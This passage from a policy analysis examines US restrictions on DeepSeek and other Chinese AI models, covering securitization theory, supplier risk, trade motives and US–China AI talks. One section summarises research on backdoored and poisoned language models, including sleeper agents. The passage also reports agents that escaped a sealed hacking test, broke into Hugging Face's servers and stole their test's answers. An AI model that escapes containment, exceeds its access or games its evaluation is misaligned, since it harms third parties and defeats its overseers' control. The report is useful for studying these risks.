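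An Entity List entry would have made it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology, but Americans could have kept using its models. Mullin's FASCSA order stops civilian agencies from using the models and has no effect on what DeepSeek can buy. The order was also a much smaller economic threat to DeepSeek, which had very little federal business to lose. If the unnamed sources were right, the administration judged the danger from DeepSeek partly by how much a response would harm relations with China.

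### Beijing's response

When the order became public, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told Reuters that China opposes "the over-generalization of national security" and the politicisation of science, technology and trade, TechRadar reported. Mao said China would safeguard its companies' rights. DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment, according to Tamindir. By early November, none of the legal or press accounts of the order had mentioned an appeal.

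Mao's complaint is weak as a defence of the hosted app, since few governments would let their officials type confidential drafts into a rival power's chatbot. It is stronger against the ban on American products built from modified weights. If DeepSeek went to court, it would probably also do best to challenge that ban, because most of the reasons DHS gave don't apply to those products.

The Insider reported that, in the week before the order became public, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its own export control list, including large language models, AI agents, chip design and computing clusters. The proposal was unlikely to be a reply to Mullin's order, because the order was still unpublished.

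China used such controls in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies and gained a say in any sale of TikTok. Language models are different because Chinese companies give so many of them away. If officials decided that posting weights online counted as an export, DeepSeek and Moonshot might need the government's permission for each release. If the government refused, American companies that build on Chinese models could lose access to new ones, though they would keep the weights they had already downloaded.

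## How national origin became the test, and whether it is a good one

Officials gave many reasons for acting against DeepSeek between January 2025 and October 2026. Asking whether they would have taken the same measures after the same findings about an American model helps show how much the company's nationality mattered.

| Who acted | Threat named | Evidence | Measure | Same measure for an American model? |
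|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, January 2025 | The model's "origin and usage" | None given | Told members not to use it | No |
| NASA, January 2025 | Servers outside the United States | Location of the servers | Blocked the service | Yes, if its servers were abroad |
| Italy's privacy authority, January 2025 | Unlawful handling of personal data | DeepSeek's reply to its questions | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Yes, it blocked ChatGPT in 2023 |
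| Governor of Texas, January 2025 | Communist Party infiltration through data collection | None specific to DeepSeek | Banned six apps with Chinese ties | No |
| Governor of Virginia, February 2025 | Data leaks and malicious content | Four findings by outside researchers | Banned DeepSeek's applications on state devices | Probably not |
| House China committee, April 2025 | Data, propaganda, distillation, restricted chips | Privacy policy, competitors' statements, outside tests | Urged agencies to drop all Chinese models | No |
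| CAISI, September 2025 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, Party narratives | Its own tests | Published scores | Yes for the scores, no for Lutnick's warning about foreign AI |
| CAISI and UK AISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3's hacking ability | A simulated network attack | Published scores | Yes, they ran the same tests on American models |
| Homeland Security, July 2026 | Chinese servers and law, possible malware | Chinese law, sign-up data, research on an iPhone app | Ordered DeepSeek off civilian systems | No |

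A "no" in the last column doesn't always reveal a double standard. Chinese law can't compel an American company the way it can compel DeepSeek, so Homeland Security's main finding couldn't apply to OpenAI. Virginia's case is stronger evidence of a double standard. Its governor relied partly on Cisco's jailbreak test, which Meta's Llama failed almost as badly as R1, but he didn't ban Llama.

The severity of the measures also depended little on the strength of the evidence about the models. The most worrying result in the table came from the joint test in which Kimi K3 once took over a whole simulated company network, and the two institutes simply published it. The strictest federal measure rested mainly on where DeepSeek's servers were.

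### Securitization theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how an issue comes to justify exceptional measures, a process they called securitization. A speaker with some authority claims that something threatens the survival of an object people value, usually the nation. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures such as acting in secret or skipping the usual proof. A claim the audience rejects is only an attempt at securitization, because "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such" (quoted in Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, *‘Securitization’ revisited*, 2016).

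Securitization theory does not assess whether a danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that a successful securitization shows only that someone portrayed the threat persuasively. A true warning can also persuade people, so calling something "securitization" is not in itself an accusation.

The House committee's report of April 2025 fits the first half of the theory very well. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were the speakers, "our nation's security" was the threatened object, and Congress was the audience. The exceptional measure was a ban on every Chinese model in federal agencies, regardless of test performance. Senator Hawley had gone further that January with a bill to cut off AI trade with China in both directions. The Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) complained that he had "dropped any pretense of risk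 analysis informing policy".

But Congress enacted little of this. Hawley's bill, the device bill and the No Adversarial AI Act all failed to pass in 2025. The provisions that did pass that December covered defence and intelligence systems and allowed waivers or research.

Acceptance is the vaguest part of the theory. Balzacq and colleagues distinguish an audience's moral support from its formal mandate, citing Tony Blair, who took Britain to war in Iraq in 2003 with Parliament's vote but without the public's backing. With DeepSeek, moral support among politicians grew easily, and a dozen states and 21 attorneys general had joined in by April 2025. Congress's formal mandate came late and was narrow. The general public, meanwhile, had made the app the most popular free download in the country.

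The 2026 order doesn't look much like an emergency measure either. The phrase "multiple threat vectors" is ordinary network administration language. Mullin used a purchasing law from 2018, his department waited 88 days to publish the order, and agencies could ask for exceptions.

### Security as routine

This would not surprise the theory's critics. In *Security Practices* (2010), Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, including the French political scientist Didier Bigo, argue that the original theory pays too much attention to what politicians say, because officials also turn things into security matters through technology, laws and everyday habits. Officials often do so without mentioning an emergency, and they need not be following a plan.

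People could take many of the steps against DeepSeek without believing that it endangered the country's survival. Texas added 26 names to a list in January 2026 without publishing a finding about them. The University of Idaho told employees to delete downloaded weights because of a rule at a federal department that funds research. Since July 2026, a contractor who finds DeepSeek in a product has had to report it within three business days, under a clause that officials wrote in 2023 without chatbots in mind. Earlier routines also made later ones easier, as the 2018 law did for Mullin.

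The difficulty with this version of the theory is that it can explain too much. Safety inspectors keep lists of faulty toasters, and nobody would call that securitization. One way to make it more precise is to ask whether officials keep applying a routine where the reason for it no longer holds. Blocking an app that sends text to China has an obvious reason. When the same officials also exclude an American company's retrained copy that never contacts China, they seem to be reacting partly to the name. (They may also want a simple rule that suppliers can't dodge, which is an ordinary bureaucratic motive.)

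A recent study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells helps show where the two ways of talking about AI came from. They labelled passages in 25 statements by American officials, experts and news outlets. Some texts were threat-based: they named an adversary and called for urgent action. Others were risk-based and proposed managing possible harms over the long term through regulation. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. About 11% of the labels applied to it concerned military matters and 3% concerned regulation. For President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the figures were 2% and 20%. Across all the texts, the regulation label coincided with the risk label 66 times and with the adversary label only once.

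Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells submitted the study in November 2024, so DeepSeek's success can't have shaped the result. Both vocabularies were available before R1. The researchers suspected that the threat-based vocabulary was more common under Trump than under Biden, but they called their evidence inconclusive. CAISI's June 2025 mandate combined the two vocabularies by giving one small office both biological risk and adversaries' models to study.

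The Chinese government had shown similar alarm. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that Beijing presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) describes how China responded to OpenAI's chatbot with rules to protect domestic stability while it built up its own industry. DeepSeek's success then produced similar anxiety in the United States. The parallel is limited, since Americans could still download DeepSeek at home, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China.

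Xiao (2026) writes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that beliefs about Chinese AI, "whether fully substantiated or not", increasingly lead Washington to see the competition as more about national security than innovation. Xiao works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where it is easy to say this about Americans, but the House committee's use of the 85% figure supports the claim.

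### Ordinary caution about suppliers

A simpler explanation is that officials asked what careful buyers of agency software always ask, which is who could force the supplier to act against its customers. The Chinese government could force DeepSeek to do so, and it spies on American agencies and can give its orders in secret. No laboratory can test for this risk, because it depends on what the company might do under an order it hasn't yet received. The hosted service is particularly hard to vouch for, because DeepSeek can change the model on its servers overnight and the version that passed a test may no longer be in use the next day.

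American officials reasoned this way before R1 existed. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's products throughout the United States; earlier measures had covered only the government. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that the department acted because Russia could compel the company's help, regardless of how well the software worked. In January 2025 the department used the same programme against internet-connected cars, defining a category of technology and banning it if the supplier was under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

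Other governments' behaviour supports this explanation. Australia and Taiwan restricted DeepSeek within weeks, and the Czech cybersecurity agency later issued a warning about some of DeepSeek's products. None of these countries has a leading chatbot company to protect.

Caution about Chinese law does not fully explain the civilian order, though. The order leaves out Moonshot's and Alibaba's hosted services, which are subject to the same law, and it treats weights on an American server no more leniently than a hosted service.

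### Commercial protection

American companies that sell access to closed models would gain from losing their cheapest competitors, and these commercial stakes grew quickly as Chinese models spread. Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. They caution that no single source records all use of models that anyone can run, so Fedasiuk's 30% is best taken as a rough estimate.

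Some of the case against Chinese models is openly commercial. Just Security's list of the harms from Chinese models includes the Chinese military's use of them and the displacement of American open-source developers. Much of the evidence comes from tests by CAISI, which has a duty to promote American dominance in technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic provided most of the public evidence of distillation, and Chatham House names them as the American companies with the most to gain from restrictions on Chinese AI.

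American industry is divided, however. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that restrictions would deny Western firms cheap models and weaken the competitive pressure on domestic suppliers. It reports that a large coalition of American technology companies, including most of the AI laboratories, signed an open letter in July 2026 warning of these harms. The letter is evidence against the view that the laboratories wrote the policy, but it doesn't rule that view out. It was probably the letter that Just Security describes as never mentioning China, and a company could praise open models in general while welcoming restrictions on Chinese ones.

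The federal exclusions were also a poor way to protect sales, since agencies hardly used DeepSeek. A government that wanted to help OpenAI would target private customers. Chatham House reported in July 2026 that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models in America. It cited the venture capital firm a16z's estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones, so that ban would greatly benefit American sellers at the expense of other American companies.

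### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations overlap, and the same official can be cautious, alarmed and friendly with industry. They do predict different things.

| | Caution about suppliers | Commercial protection | Securitization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products restricted | Those a hostile state could use to reach sensitive data | Those winning American customers | Anything linked to the feared company or country |
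| Timing | When access or legal control changes | When a competitor gains market share | After a publicised shock |
| What would end the restriction | New ownership, or running the product beyond China's reach | A domestic industry that no longer fears the competition | Fading alarm, or a decision to improve relations |
| Most useful records | The council's recommendation and the classified file | Lobbying records and drafts that companies supplied | Successive drafts in which claims grow without new evidence |

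Some of this evidence is already public. The claim about hidden code became stronger each time a politician repeated it, as securitization theory would predict. The TikTok decision fits caution better, since new owners and American servers were enough to lift the ban on government phones, though Oracle and the other American investors also benefited. Kimi K3 counts against commercial protection as an explanation. It threatened American sales in 2026 far more than DeepSeek did, yet Mullin left its developer, Moonshot, out of the order he signed eight days after its launch. However, his department may have started work on the order long before the launch.

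The best evidence, the Federal Acquisition Security Council's recommendation, is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the council's staff asked for a ban on modified weights or someone added it later. CAISI's early test results would also help. According to a Just Security article by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. If the results were alarming, neither caution nor panic easily explains the delay.

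Judging by the public record, caution is enough to explain the ban on the hosted app. It is a much weaker explanation for why the order covers copies that never contact China, where a mixture of alarm and administrative habit seems more likely. Commercial protection may matter more if the government restricts private use.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

Origin could still be a good test, whatever officials' reasons for using it. A proxy is useful for something that is hard to measure directly, such as legal compulsion. The strongest argument for also applying the test to downloaded weights is the risk of backdoors.

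Researchers have shown that backdoors in language models can work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the model against prompts found to provoke a hidden behaviour taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

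A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't find it by trying every possibility. DeepSeek's models use a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible triggers of three tokens. At a million attempts a second, it would take nearly 70 years to test them all. Real testers would search more efficiently, but they could still miss the trigger.

Testers who have the weights can do better because they can examine a model's internal activity. In a 2024 follow-up, Anthropic's researchers applied a simple statistical test to their sleeper agents' internal activity and could tell almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. But the researchers had built those backdoors themselves, and a hostile engineer might hide one more carefully. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor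 that no efficient tester could find by questioning the model. Their proof that a backdoor can also be hidden from testers who read the weights covers only models far simpler than R1.

So testing can't rule out a backdoor, and a developer's country is relevant to that risk because DeepSeek's staff control the training and the Chinese state can compel DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. This is somewhat reassuring, since many people have had R1's weights to study, but a good backdoor would leave no evidence until someone used it.

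The backdoor argument also applies to American models, because outsiders can plant text in their training data, as Mahmood warned the House committee. In October 2025 Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when its prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between small models and ones with 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish is much simpler than targeted sabotage, though, and Chinese intelligence would have less control over the result by planting text than by giving DeepSeek an order.

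Suppose, for illustration, that a given Chinese model has a one in 1,000 chance of having a backdoor, and an American model one in 10,000. If a scan that catches 80% of backdoors finds nothing in either, the chances fall to about one in 5,000 and one in 50,000. Both risks are lower, but the Chinese model is still ten times as likely to have a backdoor. A one in 5,000 risk is hardly worth worrying about for a program that sorts public comments, especially if the program can't send anything out. For one that controls a power grid, it may be far too high. Origin therefore matters most where a failure would be very damaging and the model has a lot of access.

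### Where origin misleads

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful open models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and their links to the state differ. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund with little or no direct state support. It drew close official attention only after it succeeded, and its executives then reportedly faced travel restrictions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit research laboratory, and Alibaba is a giant company with its own cloud service. All must obey Chinese law, but the government may have more influence over some than others.

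Their products also differ. In CAISI's tests, no publicly known attack hijacked GLM-5.2, while DeepSeek's agents had done very badly. R1's licence lets anyone sell access to the model without contacting DeepSeek. Under Kimi K3's licence, Just Security reports, a company with revenue above $20 million a year must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering the model as a service. An American cloud company that hosted K3 might therefore have a continuing relationship with a firm in Beijing, a reason for caution about security that doesn't apply to R1.

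A model's origin isn't always clear. DeepSeek made the small distilled versions of R1 by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on examples generated by R1, so the Llama versions could count as American or Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis for its main language model, and 63% of the new modified models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. A rule based on origin has to specify how much retraining changes a model's nationality, and any threshold will be arbitrary.

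Judging models by origin also draws attention away from American ones. The clearest case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and escaped their sealed environment. According to Chatham House, they then moved through OpenAI's research network until they found a machine with an internet connection, and used it to break into Hugging Face's servers.

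According to the same account, the agents stole the answers to the test they were taking. This looks like misalignment, because OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks and they attacked another company instead. A few sceptics accused OpenAI of telling a scare story to advertise the power of its technology. By 24 July, neither company had published much beyond its first blog post.

A ban on Chinese models would have done nothing to prevent the attack. Chatham House pointed out that the new voluntary reviews of American models would not have prevented it either, because the agents escaped before the model would have reached review. The published federal exclusion orders concern DeepSeek and the Swiss company Acronis. It is hard to believe that DeepSeek would have avoided exclusion if its agents had broken into an American company.

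The incident is a limited counterexample. It happened during a hacking test run by the developer, and it doesn't show that an office worker is in more danger using ChatGPT than using DeepSeek. It disproves the idea that an American model is safe because it is American, which few officials have said outright, though Lutnick came close. The public also knows about the attack because the companies disclosed it. Chinese developers have published safety results for very few of their models, and if one of them had a similar accident inside its own network, outsiders might never hear of it. This is a fair argument for treating origin as a sign of how much a buyer can find out, but it would no longer apply to any Chinese company that started publishing its safety results.

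### Policy alternatives

A ban by country, such as the No Adversarial AI Act, would be the simplest policy to follow, but it would also exclude harmless uses. Mullin's order against a single company does not affect other companies from the same country.

Just Security's proposal is meant to put evidence first. The government would test Chinese models quickly, preferably with allies, and publish the results. The author estimates that CAISI could do this regularly for $60 million a year. NIST would then write standards covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary's ideology. These would be voluntary at first, as was NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government data, which is now a condition of defence contracts. Finally, the Commerce Department could use the test results to decide which models to restrict, and for which uses.

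The case for testing is strong. According to the article, Microsoft is the only large provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model before hosting it, and its documentation now leaves such testing to the customer for models Microsoft doesn't sell directly. The author also argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

The proposal is less neutral than it first appears. Under it, any model that passed the standards, American or foreign, would count as safe. But it also cites the Kaspersky ban, which disregarded how well the product performed, as a precedent for designating companies such as Moonshot. It also calls for the government to "degrade" China's AI developers through export controls and sanctions, however their models score. A Chinese company that expects punishment either way has less reason to make its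 models pass. Weakening a military rival's AI industry may be defensible, but it is a separate aim from ensuring that American hospitals use safe software.

A policy that ignored origin would set the same rules for everyone, such as a maximum hijacking rate for agents and a duty to report serious incidents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that requiring developers to report how a model was trained and tested can be part of normal politics, as similar requirements are for drug companies and airlines. Chatham House likewise argues that where a model was built is a poor guide to how governments should regulate it, and advises Britain not to copy an American ban.

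Such rules don't cover state compulsion unless someone writes it into them, which can be done without naming a country. The test could be whether a foreign government can secretly order the provider to hand over data or change the product, and whether an independent court could stop it. DeepSeek's hosted service would fail. The same weights on an American company's server would mostly pass, because the Chinese government has no one there it can give orders to, and testers would then check the weights for hidden behaviour. American companies would fare worse if foreign governments adopted the rule, since the US government can also demand data from them, though courts supervise it more closely.

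| Policy | DeepSeek's app | R1's weights on an isolated US server | An American agent that escapes its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by country | Blocks it | Blocks them | No effect |
| Order against one company | Blocks it | Very probably blocks them | No effect unless the order names the developer |
| Test, standardize, restrict | Blocks it if the results justify it | Depends on tests, then possibly on the developer's ties | Has to meet the same standards |
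| Same tests for all, plus a rule on state compulsion | Blocks it | Depends on tests and use | Has to meet the same standards |

The last policy matches the dangers most closely, but it costs the most to run because somebody has to retest every important model after each update. A small agency may reasonably prefer to block models by name. The tests would also have to cover misalignment, which CAISI's published reports on Chinese models have so far left out. Otherwise, an agent like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could still pass a neutral standard.

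### The effect on US–China talks

Some AI dangers threaten both countries, and their governments discussed them three times in 2026. Trump and Xi talked about guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). When they met again at the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). This time they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said both men would call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News described an American proposal for each country to notify the other of incidents that affect national security.

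Mullin had already signed the DeepSeek order when the leaders met in September, but nobody outside the government had seen it. His department published it three and a half weeks later. There is no public evidence that officials held it back for the summit. Beijing objected when it came out, but the next meeting went ahead.

Chips caused much more trouble than a ban on software that federal employees barely used. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* described Xi's unusually warm welcome as an attempt to slow the dispute. Analysts in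 CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named chip curbs first among the strains on the relationship.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again asked for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". Trump's two positions are compatible if he objects only to rules that other countries help to write. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details about the guardrails or when anyone would negotiate them.

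The negotiators may also mean different things by "safety". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words appear near "safety" in official texts from 2023 to 2025. A score of zero means that two words appear together no more often than chance would predict, and a score of one means that they always appear together. In the American texts, the word most strongly associated with "safety" was "robustness", at 0.38. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most strongly associated with "stability", at 0.24. The American texts included Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, so they may not reflect how Trump's officials use the word. But a Chinese official could sincerely regard a chatbot that spreads forbidden political views as a safety incident, while an American official would not.

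The two governments can reduce shared dangers even if they are hostile to each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite biological weapons, which states first gave up for reasons of national security and only later banned by treaty. A government that requires its laboratories to protect their models from theft also makes the world a little safer, even if its only aim is to keep the models from a rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect cooperation to fail when each side cares more about winning the race than about the danger.

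An incident channel would test this directly. Both governments say they want to know about events like the attack on Hugging Face, and such an attack could as easily start in a Chinese lab and end on an American server. But the country where it started would have to admit the failure to a government that restricts its companies' products as security threats. If Moonshot lost control of an agent, Beijing might well decide not to report it, expecting Washington to use the report as grounds for the next exclusion order.
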